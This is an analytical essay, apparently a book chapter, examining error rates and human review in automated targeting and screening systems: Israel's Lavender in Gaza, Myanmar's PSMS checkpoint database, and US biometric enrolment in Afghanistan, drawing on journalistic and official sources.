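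After the attack the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target, whatever his rank. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior members before the war and didn't know who they were. The army used Lavender to supply the names. The commander of Unit 8200, Israel's main signals intelligence unit, had argued for such a machine in a 2021 book published under a pen name, and had described people as a "bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets.

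### How Lavender rated people

Lavender's developers gave it data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The software picked out features these people shared, looked for the same features in surveillance data on most of Gaza's residents, and gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100.

The computer scientist Rainer Rehak, who wrote a paper on Lavender with the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock, calls the method positive-unlabeled learning in their joint interview, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026). The training data contain some confirmed militants and a much larger unlabelled group. SKYNET's analysts could treat a random sample as harmless, but a random sample of 100,000 people in Gaza would have included about 2,000 militants, based on a later Israeli list. The software therefore has to estimate how many militants the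 unlabelled group contains, and if that estimate is too high, the ratings will be too.

The officers did not give a full list of the features Lavender used. The 2021 book suggests using features such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. If Lavender used the last two, the war made them much less informative. One officer said that Palestinians changed phones all the time during the fighting, and the bombing drove almost everyone in Gaza from their homes.

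The army had to set a threshold, the rating at which a person became a target. A colonel who ran Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described this step in a 2023 lecture about a similar system, which the army had used in 2021 to find commanders of Hamas missile squads. In the war that followed, B. said, the army changed the threshold according to the demand for targets. On days when too few people met the threshold, the army lowered it, and superiors shouted at the staff to bring more targets. At its peak the list had 37,000 names.

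Under Elkan's rule, a deployer should lower its threshold only if misses have become more harmful or wrong flags less harmful, and running out of names changes neither. The pressure B. described resembles the arrest quotas in Xinjiang, where officials also had to find a certain number of people regardless of the evidence.

### Where the 10% comes from

According to Abraham, about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and concluded that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the evidence behind each name.

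The remaining 10% is the share of flags that are wrong. If it held for all 37,000 people, 3,700 of them were not militants. To find the false positive rate, the table assumes a population of 2.2 million and takes the number of militants from an Israeli intelligence database of 2025, which listed about 47,700:

| | Militants | Harmless people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 33,300 | 3,700 | 37,000 |
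| Not marked | 14,400 | 2,148,600 | 2,163,000 |
| Total | 47,700 | 2,152,300 | 2,200,000 |

The false positive rate is 3,700 out of 2,152,300, or about 0.17%. An officer approving a strike on a marked man would face a one-in-ten chance that he was the wrong man, even though Lavender cleared 99.8% of harmless people and 99.2% of all its verdicts were correct. SKYNET's weaker random forest had almost the same false positive rate, 0.18%, but a far larger share of its flags would have been wrong. This is because couriers were much rarer in Pakistan than militants were in Gaza, where about 1 person in 46 was on the Israeli list.

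The 0.17% is also an average that includes people who were never at much risk. Women and small children make up most of Gaza's population, and the army assumed that any woman on the list was a mistake. Adult men are roughly a quarter of the population. If everyone wrongly flagged was an adult man, about 1 in 140 harmless men was on the list.

Sampling error is the smallest source of uncertainty in the 10% figure. With a sample of 300, the true share of wrong flags could be anywhere from about 7% to 14%, or between 2,600 and 5,100 people. The threshold matters more, because the officers did not say which one was in force when the staff drew their sample, and a lower threshold adds people who look less like militants. Suppose the sample came from a list of 20,000, of whom 2,000 were harmless, and the army later added 17,000 lower-rated people, of whom 30% were harmless. The full list would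 then contain 7,100 harmless people, or 19%.

It is also unclear what the staff counted as an error. Abraham reports at one point that they checked for affiliation with Hamas and at another that the 10% did not belong to its military wing. Hamas ran Gaza's government, so many thousands of people worked for it without fighting. If the staff counted employees such as police clerks as correct identifications, more than 10% of the people marked were not fighters.

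### Who resembles a militant

B. blamed most of the errors on phones. A Hamas member might give his phone to a son, an older brother or a stranger, and the army would then bomb the new owner at home with his family. This is a false match, in which the system attaches a militant's phone history to somebody else. Second-hand phones are common in poor places, and more common during a war. The system also made false matches with people who had the same name and nickname as a Hamas member.

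The officers also mentioned police, civil defence workers (Gaza's rescue and fire service) and relatives of militants, who were at risk because of how they communicated. A fireman calls colleagues at odd hours, goes to places the army has just bombed and has official contacts who belong to Hamas. An aid worker arranging a convoy with the local authorities would probably leave similar traces, though the officers did not mention aid workers.

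Someone who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said these errors came partly from its training. The team had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely, and its examples of militants included civil defence workers and staff of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. A system trained this way learns to recognise rescuers and officials, and it will also flag people who communicate in similar ways but have never worked for either body. A reviewer who uses the same loose definition will count many of those flags as correct. Police officers and rescuers are generally civilians under the laws of war unless they join the fighting.

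One officer doubted that anyone could define who belongs to Hamas, or settle whether unpaid helpers and people who left years ago should be included. Human Rights Watch (2024) similarly concluded that Lavender and three other Israeli digital tools rely on faulty data and inexact approximations.

### Twenty seconds

B. said that once the army had adopted the lists, the only check on a junior target was confirming that he was male, usually by listening to his voice. Each check took about 20 seconds, and B. did dozens a day. He felt he contributed nothing to the decision except "a stamp of approval".

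This check could catch a phone that had passed to a militant's wife, but not one that had passed to his brother. It also could not catch a policeman or a man who shared a militant's name. Nor did it reliably exclude children, since another officer said that Lavender had marked some minors. The army could have used the check to monitor the system. The check assumed that every woman on the list was an error, so a rise in the number of women would have suggested that errors among men were rising too. None of the officers mentioned anyone keeping a count of the women.

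Two of the officers defended the practice. B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a serious argument, because everyone in the room had lost people on 7 October, and angry humans choosing targets by hand might have made more mistakes. But the same people still set the threshold and decided how many civilians could die, so using a machine removed emotion from only part of the process. The other officer said that verifying a junior militant was not worth the manpower.

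Checking all 37,000 people would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds each. At 20 minutes each, it would take about 12,300 hours, or three weeks for 100 analysts working 40 hours a week. That is a lot of work during a war, but it is possible. This matters legally because, as in the case of the school in Minab, attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target. The laws of war don't require certainty, and soldiers under fire often shoot with less than 90% confidence. A man asleep at home poses no such urgent threat, and a 20-minute check of his file might have shown, for example, that he had bought his phone in a market.

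### From the flag to the house

The army then had to locate the man. It found it easiest to attack targets at home, usually at night, because its surveillance systems could link everyone in Gaza to a home. A program called "Where's Daddy?" tracked thousands of people at once and alerted an officer when one of them came home. Fairly junior officers could decide whom to track, and one told Abraham that he had added about 1,200 people on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Because the army attacked men at home, a mistake about one man also endangered his wife, his children and anyone else who lived with him.

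The choice of weapon also endangered the targets' neighbours. Three officers said that the army used only unguided bombs on junior targets, to save more expensive ones. An unguided bomb usually destroyed the whole house, and in a building of a few storeys it could kill everyone inside. The army would leave a junior target alone if he lived in a tower block, because hitting a single floor required a costly precision bomb.

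The army also set in advance how many civilians a strike on a junior target could kill. Two officers gave this limit as 15 and 20 for the first weeks of the war. B. recalled that it was 15 in the first week, fell to five and later rose again. The army accepted more than 100 civilian deaths in strikes on some senior commanders. Peter Gersten, an American general who helped run the air war against Islamic State, said the US limit was typically zero for a low-level commander and was 30 for Osama bin Laden.

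To apply the limit, officers needed to know how many people were in the house. In earlier wars, staff had watched a building to find out. This time, according to Abraham, software took the number of residents before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly fled. Suppose a street had ten houses with ten residents each, and half the residents left. The software would count five people in each house. If the 50 who stayed moved into the five strongest houses, each of those would hold ten people but would still count as within a limit of five. One officer described bombing a house where several families were hiding without the army's knowledge.

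Strikes sometimes hit houses when the target was not there. One strike took place at three in the morning, seven hours after the tracking system had located a man at home. He had since moved elsewhere with his family, and two other families with children were in the building. Three officers had witnessed a strike on a house that turned out not to contain the target.

A simple calculation shows how these stages add up. Another officer, A., gave the example of one militant in a house with ten civilians. Suppose that the army makes 100 such strikes and that 10% of the flags are wrong:

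| | Militants killed | Wrongly flagged men killed | Bystanders killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 strikes on correct flags | 90 | 0 | 900 |
| 10 strikes on wrong flags | 0 | 10 | 100 |

Each wrong flag costs 11 lives, ten of them people Lavender had not marked. But the correct flags account for 900 of the 1,010 civilian deaths, so even a perfect detector would have prevented only 11% of them. The decision to bomb junior militants at home, and the number of bystanders the army would accept, matter far more than the error rate. (The limits were maximums, and the average number of people in the houses is unknown.)

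After strikes in earlier wars, Israeli intelligence had checked who had died, partly by listening to relatives' phone calls. It dropped this step for junior targets to save time, so officers often didn't know whether they had killed the target, let alone how many others. The army also couldn't find out whether the 10% error rate from its original sample still held.

### The military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) gave their fullest reply to The Guardian, with which +972 had shared the officers' accounts. The IDF said it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" that cross-references intelligence sources to produce current information on members of armed groups, and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It said its directives require an analyst to examine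 each target independently and verify that it meets the definition of a target in international law and the IDF's additional restrictions.

In its reply, the IDF also rejected the claims about bystanders. It said that for every target, commanders weigh the expected military advantage against the expected harm to civilians, using the information they have before the strike, and that they do not approve strikes by category. It said that members of an organised armed group are lawful targets and that its policy on this had not changed during the war. It described unguided bombs as standard weapons that its aircraft can drop very precisely, and said that a clear majority of the munitions it used were guided. It argued that Hamas fights from homes, hospitals, mosques and schools and uses civilians as human shields. It also said that it investigates exceptional incidents and "outright rejects"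 the claim that it had a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes. UPI (2024) reported that IDF spokesman Nadav Shoshani publicly defended Lavender again a few days later.

The officers accepted part of this, saying that Hamas's tunnels run under hospitals and schools and that Hamas keeps military equipment near civilian buildings. But they said the army routinely bombed junior suspects in houses where there was no military activity.

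### Can both accounts be true?

In *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), war crimes researcher Christopher Elliott argues that the IDF's account and the officers' account can largely be reconciled. He suggests that the IDF describes what its tools are for and how its procedures should work, while the officers describe what happened in the first weeks of the war, when a database meant to give analysts a starting point became a way of approving targets. Both sides agree that software collected names and that a person signed off each strike, and Elliott notes that the IDF did not explicitly deny the 20-second check.

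This explains most, but not all, of the disagreement. If Lavender rates people by their resemblance to known militants, it tries to predict who is a militant, and the IDF says it has no system that does this. The colonel described such a system in the 2023 lecture. The lecture concerned an earlier operation, so it does not show what the army used after October 2023, but it makes the denial harder to accept.

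Elliott also relies on the pace of the bombing. In its first 100 hours the air force hit 3,600 targets, or 36 an hour, and he estimates that about ten military lawyers were on duty at any time. He finds it implausible that they could review targets properly at that rate. But each lawyer would have had about 17 minutes per target, much longer than 20 seconds. The figures also predate the army's sweeping approval of Lavender's lists, so they show general haste but are not evidence about Lavender.

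In a comment on the article, a former US military lawyer named Cox, who had reviewed thousands of targets, objected that a lawyer need not see every file. Cox called it reasonable to think that the IDF had used technology to follow the law while improving its targeting, and warned against relying on unnamed sources. That warning is fair, but the number of officers behind each of Abraham's claims varies a good deal:

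| Claim | Officers who made it |
|---|---|
| Lavender marked about 37,000 people | 4 |
| The army used only unguided bombs on junior targets | 3 |
| A strike hit a house the target had left | 3 |
| The limit on bystanders was 15 or 20 | 2, who gave different figures |
| Mass strikes on junior targets lasted only a week or two | 1 |

The last of these claims, which Abraham attributes to an officer called E., is hard to fit with the others. E. said that the army stopped the campaign mainly to save bombs. But if the army adopted the lists automatically only after two weeks, such a short campaign would have ended just as the lists came into full use. Another officer said that the tracking systems included everyone Lavender had marked a few weeks after the war began. The officers agreed that by April 2024 the army had stopped generating junior targets in large numbers, partly under American pressure.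 B. spoke of killing "thousands", but nobody has published a count of strikes on people Lavender marked. The 3,700 is therefore an estimate of harmless people on a list, and the number of them who died could be much smaller.

*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the IDF opens its systems, but that the evidence points to speed rather than accuracy. That seems right. Several consistent accounts describe a rating system and a hurried review, though very few support the exact numbers.

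### How many of the dead were fighters?

*Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a joint investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian published in August 2025, reports figures from a classified database that Israeli military intelligence keeps on members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. The database had 47,653 names, which sources said came from the groups' own documents. By May 2025 the army considered 7,330 of these people certainly dead and another 1,570 probably dead, 8,900 in all. Gaza's Health Ministry had counted 53,000 deaths by then. If that count included all 8,900, 83% of the dead were not on the list.

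The true share of civilians may be somewhat lower. The database leaves out fighters the army could not identify by name and people who fought without belonging to either group. The army also made the deaths of junior targets harder to record by dropping its checks on them. But the ministry's figure probably misses many of the dead, which could raise the share. An Israeli spokesman claimed in December 2023 that two civilians died for every militant. That ratio would hold in May 2025 only if the database had missed about half of all the militants killed.

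Israeli officials had publicly given much higher totals, including 20,000 militants killed by January 2025. Intelligence sources traced some of these to an older estimate by the army's Southern Command, which relied on reports from officers in the field. One battalion in Rafah recorded about 100 dead Palestinians as terrorists, although one of its officers said all but two had been unarmed. An intelligence source complained that people "are promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death". The US did the same in Somalia, where it at first counted a four-year-old girl as a terrorist.

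The IDF's first statement did not dispute the figures and described the count as a complex process that draws on many sources. Three weeks later, after The Guardian asked about the same data, the IDF said it wanted to rephrase its response and called the figures incorrect, without giving others. It confirmed that the database exists.

The 83% covers everyone who died, including bystanders and people killed in ground fighting and shelling as well as air strikes, so it doesn't measure Lavender's error rate. In the worked example above, 92% of the dead were civilians although only 10% of the flags were wrong. The later course of the war also suggests that the high civilian share had other causes. According to The Guardian's *Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel* (2025), data from the conflict monitor ACLED imply that about 94% of the people Israeli forces killed in the six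 months after March 2025 were civilians. By then, if the officers are right, the mass strikes on junior militants had been over for at least a year.

United Nations figures are consistent with the officers' description of attacks on homes. Of the people killed in the first month, 6,120, more than half, belonged to 1,340 families. Part of that month came before the army adopted Lavender's lists, so the figure reflects the policy of bombing homes more than the software.

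Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that Israel could not have killed on this scale without AI. By 10 November 2023 the army had attacked 15,000 targets, more than twice as many as in the whole 2014 war. But one of Ben Daniel's own examples weakens the argument. When the chief of staff told Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu early in the war that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets, Netanyahu reportedly answered, "I don't care about targets", and told him to bring down buildings. His government might have bombed just as heavily without any list. Ben Daniel argues more convincingly that lists let the army present mass bombing as thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions. Lawyers judge each strike by itself, so their reviews may never show how many strikes rest on wrong flags.

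### Inquiries and remedies

Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths by February 2026. Israeli military officials had long disputed the ministry's numbers but reportedly accepted a figure of about 70,000 that January. These totals do not show who was wrongly flagged. Finding out would require comparing Lavender's lists with the dead, and only the Israeli military has the lists.

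Israel's own justice system has punished very few people. Owen (2026), in *Israel’s military ‘justice’ system is working exactly as intended*, counts two soldiers convicted of harming Palestinians since October 2023 and calls the few investigations into well-known massacres a smokescreen. In November 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Netanyahu and the former defence minister Yoav Gallant, mainly over the denial of food and other essentials to people in Gaza. Those cases concern decisions by senior leaders, not the accuracy of a target list. An Israeli military intelligence unit faced one consequence in 2025, when Microsoft, a supplier, withdrew some services from it.

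Woodcock and Rehak argue that using Lavender leads to systematic violations of the laws of war. In *Naza*, a documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor, soldiers describe the army's targeting methods. The film, named after the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, won a special jury prize at the Venice film festival in September 2026.

None of this compensates a family whose son was killed because he had inherited a suspected fighter's phone. Israeli law exempts the state from paying for acts of war, and since 2014 it has barred nearly all claims by residents of Gaza. To bring a claim, the family would also have to know that a rating had led to the strike. The army stopped checking whom it had killed in strikes on junior targets, so it may have no record that he was the wrong man.

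## Checkpoint screening in Myanmar

In Myanmar, the government itself runs the screening, and the people it flags are its own citizens. The army seized power in February 2021 and has been fighting armed resistance groups ever since. It also pursues members of the Civil Disobedience Movement (CDM), the teachers, doctors and other public employees who walked out in protest at the coup. Soldiers, police and allied militias run road checkpoints across the country. Many of them can now use a tablet or phone to check whether a traveller is wanted.

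The software is generally known as the Person Scrutinization and Monitoring System (PSMS). The authorities have published some arrest figures for it but no error rate, and outsiders disagree about whether it uses AI.

### What happens at a checkpoint

In May 2025, a former medical student who had joined the Civil Disobedience Movement (CDM) was on a bus from Yangon that stopped at a checkpoint near Mawlamyine, the capital of Mon State. She told Frontier Myanmar (*Electronic oppression*, 2025) that the driver's assistant collected everyone's identity cards and a policeman typed details from some of them into a tablet. Nobody on the bus had any trouble. In earlier years, officers had usually just glanced at the cards and the passengers' faces.

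The tablet connects to a national population database that marks people wanted for arrest. The immigration ministry began building the database in 2022 by typing in paper records for what it said were 52 million citizens. The ministry has since scanned the fingerprints, faces and irises of people over ten, probably millions of them.

Sources disagree about when the system came into use. Human Rights Myanmar, a campaign group, dates it to March 2024, while Frontier Myanmar reports that police introduced the checks on highways in March 2025. Officials had been screening people against the database at airports and passport offices since at least 2023, so the dates may refer to different places. The checks have since spread to hotels and express trains. The broadcaster DVB (2026) reported in November that soldiers, police and immigration officers in Yangon were entering homes, photographing everyone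 inside and comparing their papers with the data on a tablet.

A flag does not always lead to an arrest. A government clerk who had joined the CDM tried to cross the bridge at Tachileik, on the Thai border, in April 2025. An immigration officer entered his number and showed him the words "Black List" on the screen. According to Burma News International's *Junta Uses PSMS System to Track and Arrest Opponents*, the officer told him he could not leave the country but did not detain him.

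### 1,657 arrests and a list of 50,000

The best-known figure for arrests through the system, 1,657 between 7 March and 21 May 2025, probably covers only Mandalay Region. Frontier Myanmar traces it to an Eleven Media report about the police in that region alone, and the Myanmar Internet Project's *Myanmar Digital Coup Quarterly* (2025) also attributes it to the region's police. Human Rights Myanmar, however, attributes the figure to the military and presents it as a nationwide result. If the figure is regional, it amounts to about 22 arrests a day in Mandalay Region, and the national total for those weeks would be higher.

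A later figure comes from police reports that the Myanmar Internet Project summarised in August 2026. Checkpoint inspections and hotel guest checks led to 746 arrests, about 12 a day, in the first two months of Min Aung Hlaing's term as head of the administration formed after the elections of December 2025 and January 2026. It is unclear whether this figure covers the whole country, so comparing it with the earlier one does not show that arrests have fallen. If they have, one reason could be that people who expect to be on the list have stopped travelling.

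Neither figure measures how many flags were wrong. The police did not say how many people they checked, how many they released or what the arrested people had done. The 1,657 included alleged deserters and people the police described as common criminals, and some of these people may have been dangerous.

In February 2026 the Spring Revolution Database, which collects evidence of the military's crimes, warned that the system held the personal data of about 50,000 targeted people, as reported in Mizzima's *Myanmar junta deploys AI-powered Russian and Chinese tracking system* (2026). Fulcrum's *Myanmar’s Digital Authoritarianism* (2026), an analysis by the political scientist Su Mon Thazin Aung, gives the same figure. However, the Myanmar Internet Project had already cited reports of a 50,000-name list in June 2025. The later claims probably repeat the earlier one, since a list that officials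 keep adding to is unlikely to have stayed the same size for eight months. None of these sources explains who counted the names.

Details of individual cases also need some care. Mizzima, citing the same group, says a 29-year-old woman was arrested at a checkpoint in Kalaw, Shan State, on 20 December, but two sources had already reported her arrest in July 2025.

### Does the system use AI?

Human Rights Myanmar described the PSMS as a combination of AI, digital identity cards and facial recognition that could identify someone from an image of their face alone. Wai Phyo Mint and Bamrungchok (2026), analysts at the digital rights group Access Now, also call it "facial recognition-powered" in *Five Years After Coup, Myanmar’s Digital Authoritarianism Enters New Phase* and mention reports of iris scans at roadside checkpoints.

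Frontier Myanmar's sources described a much simpler process, in which officials were in practice checking personal details by hand against the digitised database. Frontier could not establish who had supplied the system. Some news outlets said it was built with Russian help, others pointed to the Chinese company Huawei, and the Spring Revolution Database lists both.

Travellers' accounts support Frontier's version. A young man from Mawlamyine says in Burma News International's *Mon State sees tighter enforcement of PSMS surveillance system* that soldiers wrote down his identity number and checked it on their phones. The clerk at Tachileik also saw an officer enter a number. Looking up a number in a database does not require AI.

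Human Rights Myanmar has itself become more cautious. Its paper *The effect of digital repression on transitional justice in Myanmar*, from January 2026, said that the military's surveillance tools reportedly included "perhaps facial recognition". Two months later, its *Protecting Myanmar’s HRDs in the digital age* described the PSMS as a check of identity cards against a central list, and discussed facial recognition separately, as a feature of the street cameras in Yangon, Mandalay and the capital.

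The strongest evidence on the other side is a more recent disclosure by the Ministry of Home Affairs, reported by the Myanmar Internet Project, that "high-level checkpoints" combine PSMS searches with AI facial recognition, biometric matching and identity card checks. This summary is second-hand, and it doesn't include the number of checkpoints that work this way or the number of arrests that began with a facial recognition match. Still, a ministry has little reason to invent a practice that its critics accuse it of, except perhaps to frighten people.

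Both accounts could be right about different places and dates. In 2025 most checks on the road were probably number searches, and by mid-2026 some larger checkpoints seem to have added face matching. No published case shows that police arrested someone at a checkpoint because of a face match alone, and no good evidence shows that software decides who goes on the list. A security industry insider told Fulcrum that the system was not yet fully integrated and that the authorities still relied on informants and hand-compiled watchlists.

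### Why better matching would not help most of those flagged

A number search can still produce a false match. An immigration officer told Frontier Myanmar that the old paper forms were full of errors and that staff copying them "often had to guess what was written". A wrong digit or a shared name could link one person's warrant to someone else. The officer said the records became complete and correct only when people came in for biometric registration, so these errors should become rarer as more people do so.

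In most of the reported cases, officers identified the right person, and the problem was the entry itself. The list reportedly includes CDM members, deserters and people accused of giving money to the resistance. Human Rights Myanmar says that officials also add political prisoners released under amnesties. In February 2026 the Myanmar Internet Project cited a news report that the authorities were systematically checking people whose bank accounts they had closed. Police also use the system to arrest relatives of people connected with the resistance, according to DMG's *Junta steps up arrests of civilians in Yangon* (2025).

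Some people on such a list are dangerous. The resistance includes armed groups that attack soldiers and officials, and flagging one of their fighters is a correct detection, whatever one thinks of the government. A protest leader in Mandalay told Burma News International that many revolutionary groups had entered the cities to help after the 2025 earthquake, and that an identity number check could now expose their members. Someone who sent money to an armed group is harder to classify, and the evidence for most of these accusations is not public. A teacher on strike or a man who has avoided the draft is not a threat in any ordinary sense.

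In a hypothetical case, 100 people on the list pass through a checkpoint, and ten of them are planning attacks. If officers recognise 60% of listed people, they arrest six attackers and 54 harmless people. If new technology lets them recognise all 100, they arrest ten attackers and 90 harmless people. Harmless people still make up 90% of those arrested, but 36 more of them are in custody.

People listed in the database may not know it. Frontier Myanmar describes a university student whom police reportedly arrested in Shan State in May 2025 because the database labelled her, without her knowledge, as having financed terrorism three years earlier. Having the right documents doesn't protect listed people either. The woman whom soldiers arrested at Kalaw had every document she needed, including a travel recommendation from her local administration, according to Progressive Voice's *Digital Tyranny*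 (2025). The soldiers were looking for her, and the documents confirmed her identity.

### Conscription and bribes

For young men, an identity check can also lead to conscription. The military activated a conscription law in February 2024 and had drafted about 70,000 men by July 2025, nearly 5,000 per training batch, DMG reported. In the first week of that July, a local monitoring group counted 59 arrests in 12 townships of Yangon Region and attributed them to a shortage of recruits. Roadside checks were one of the methods used, but it is unclear how many of the 59 arrests involved the PSMS.

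The link was more explicit by November 2026. People close to the local administration told DVB that their superiors had ordered PSMS checks of households to find CDM members, people linked to the resistance, people with warrants and people eligible for the draft. Residents said the checks intensified each time a new training batch was due. A source close to the military said looking for conscripts gave officials a pretext to catch opponents on the same visit. Officials can therefore have a reason to stop a man of draft age even if nobody suspects him of anything.

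Some travellers pay soldiers to avoid arrest or long questioning. A driver told Burma News International that soldiers at the Mawlamyine checkpoint looked through a teacher's phone, nearly arrested her, and released her only after she gave them money. At another checkpoint in Mon State, soldiers demanded at least 20,000 kyats (about $4.50) from each traveller whose card showed an address outside the area, and up to 300,000 kyats from each lorry. They questioned people who refused at length. Burma News International's *Escalating Extortion at Key Mon State Checkpoint Targets Long-Distance Travelers and Cargo* reported these demands in August 2026 but does not connect them with the PSMS. Soldiers can extort money without software, but a warning on a screen gives them a much stronger threat.

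Bribery changes the calculation behind Elkan's rule for choosing a threshold. At worst, the deployers discussed so far lost nothing from a wrong flag, but a soldier who can sell a traveller's release profits from any flag, right or wrong. He therefore has a reason to stop everyone who looks able to pay. He also has a reason to release a real fighter who pays more, so bribery can increase both misses and false positives.

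Brokers with official connections will check, for a fee, whether someone is marked for arrest. A CDM teacher in Yangon paid 70,000 kyats, about $16, and learned that the strike was not on his record. He told Frontier Myanmar that he could then travel in peace. Many countries would let citizens request this information through an official procedure, but in Myanmar getting it depends on money and contacts. Buyers also cannot check whether the answer is right or will still be right the following month.

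People who can't pay for reassurance stay at home. The young man in Mawlamyine said he tried not to go out unless he had to, and drivers on the Mon State route increasingly refuse passengers from out of town. Arrest figures don't include these harms, which affect many people the system has never flagged.

### Which travellers the police check

Checking every passenger on a bus takes too long, so officers choose whom to check. On the bus to Mawlamyine, according to the driver's assistant, the policeman picked out young men and women from regions where the resistance was strong, such as Rakhine and Magway. Rakhine State is home to the Rakhine and Rohingya minorities, but most people in Magway belong to the Bamar majority, so the policeman seems to have selected people by region and age rather than strictly by ethnicity. These choices also affect who appears in the arrest records, as they do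 with police patrols.

Neither the authorities nor the groups that monitor them appear to have published a count of checks by region or ethnic group. Many reports of arrests come from Shan State, Mon State and Karenni State. A lorry driver told DVB (2026) that the Shan State checkpoints at Loilen and the Ta Kaw bridge were notorious for arrests. All three states have large minority populations, but several of the people arrested there were travellers from Yangon. The largest published figure comes from Mandalay Region, probably because its police chose to release one.

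Many Rohingya travellers have no valid identity card, so a search by ID number can't clear them. Human Rights Myanmar warns that the authorities may use the system to pick out such people deliberately. It also reports allegations that street cameras flagged members of ethnic minorities by their clothing and that police then detained them for weeks without charge.

### How often could a face match be wrong?

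Who bears the cost of false positives depends heavily on what the software compares. If an officer enters a card number and the software compares the traveller's face with just the photo on that record, a harmless traveller gets into trouble only when the software fails to match them to their own photo, perhaps because the photo is old.

If a camera compares each face with everyone on a list, there are many more chances to be wrong. Let m be the probability that the software confuses two different people, and N the number of people on the list. If the comparisons are independent, the probability that a traveller who is not on the list matches somebody who is on it is

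1 − (1 − m)^N

With 50,000 people on the list and m at one in a million, the chance of a false match is 4.9%. Lowering it to 0.05% would require an m of one in 100 million. Identifying an unknown person from the face alone, as Human Rights Myanmar said the system could, would be harder still. At one in a million, each search of ten million photographs would return about ten wrong people. The errors are also not independent, because people of the same sex, age and ancestry are more likely to be confused with each other. A group that makes up much of the list will therefore suffer more false matches than the formula gives.

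Error rates for different populations are available only where someone has permission to measure them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face-matching software from developers around the world. In a 2019 study, it compared photographs of immigration applicants from 24 countries, using the same threshold for everyone. False matches were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and least common among Eastern Europeans, with rates often differing by a factor of 10 to 100. Many algorithms developed in China did not have higher error rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the training photographs matter. Newer algorithms tested by NIST are generally more accurate but still show regional gaps.

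The 24 countries included Thailand and Vietnam but not Myanmar. A result for Thai faces might apply fairly well to some of Myanmar's peoples, but it would apply poorly to the Rohingya, whose ancestry is closer to that of people in Bangladesh.

In Britain, the Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test the software that police use to search their national database of custody photographs. The results, published in December 2025, give the share of searches for people not in the database that nevertheless returned a match. At a low threshold this was 4% for Asian faces and 0.04% for white ones. ("Asian" in Britain usually refers to people of South Asian origin.)

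Neither rate is an estimate for Myanmar, where the software, the threshold, the cameras and the list are all different. They do show how much depends on a number that nobody there has published. Suppose that 100,000 people pass a camera, that 100 of them are on the list, which is roughly the proportion if 50,000 of 52 million people are listed, and that the camera recognises all 100:

| False positive rate | People wrongly matched | Share of matches that are wrong |
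|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | 40 | 29% |
| 4% | 3,996 | 98% |

The table counts only false matches, not wrongful listings.

Human Rights Myanmar reports a concern that the military trained its systems largely on the faces of Bamar men from old arrest records, which would produce more false positives among women and minorities. The NIST results make this plausible, but the group offers no evidence about the training data, and the software's supplier is uncertain.

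### Why there is no test for Myanmar

The immigration ministry already has most of what a test would require. It holds face scans, probably of millions of people, linked to their names and other details. A small team could take several thousand photographs from each region, run them through the checkpoint software and count the false matches.

Nobody outside the government can do this without the software, its threshold and the photographs, and an insider who passed them on would risk prison. According to Human Rights Myanmar's *Myanmar’s repressive use of AI to counter “terrorism”* (2025), officials and contractors who disclose anything about the system face criminal penalties under the Official Secrets Act and the Counter-Terrorism Law.

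The government also has little reason to order a test, because a false match has almost no consequences for the military. Human Rights Myanmar says that the courts convict every human rights defender brought before them and that domestic legal remedies are "completely absent". A traveller whom the software confused with a wanted person would have to persuade the officers at the checkpoint, or pay them. Even in Britain, where ministers have to answer to Parliament, newspapers and courts, measuring the bias did not lead to a lasting correction. The Guardian reported that British police leaders raised the threshold after learning of the bias, then lowered it again when forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

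## Biometric records in Afghanistan before and after 2021

US forces and the Afghan government they supported spent about 15 years collecting the fingerprints, irises and faces of millions of people, largely to find Taliban insurgents. In August 2021 the Taliban took over the country and captured some of the biometric equipment.

### Enrolling the population

American forces began collecting biometric records in earnest in 2006, according to the National Security Archive (2021), a research institute in Washington. Soldiers used a handheld device called HIIDE to photograph a person's face, scan the irises and take fingerprints. They added details such as home and occupation, and the record went into the Pentagon's central biometric database.

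A US military guide quoted in Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans* called for enrolling "every person who lives within an operational area". The journalist Annie Jacobsen reports that the Pentagon aimed to cover 80% of Afghans, or about 24 million people. By 2012 the US Army and the Afghan government had records on more than 2.5 million, about 8% of the population, according to Biometric Update's *Afghanistan using biometrics on wide scale for security*. *Biometric data flows and unintended consequences of counterterrorism* (2022) notes that it remains unknown how close the Pentagon eventually came to its goal.

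The records covered insurgents, but also many people who were not suspects, including bystanders and the government's own soldiers. Some villagers volunteered, and anyone who wanted to work on an American base had to enrol. In its *Annex J (Biographical and Biometric Data)*, the American-led task force CJTF-101 required commanders to enrol even people they held briefly and then released. In late 2009 the Afghan government set up a similar system to keep Taliban members out of its army and police. *Afghans improve biometrics capability, take step forward* (Stump, 2010) describes Afghan soldiers enrolling new recruits in Kabul.

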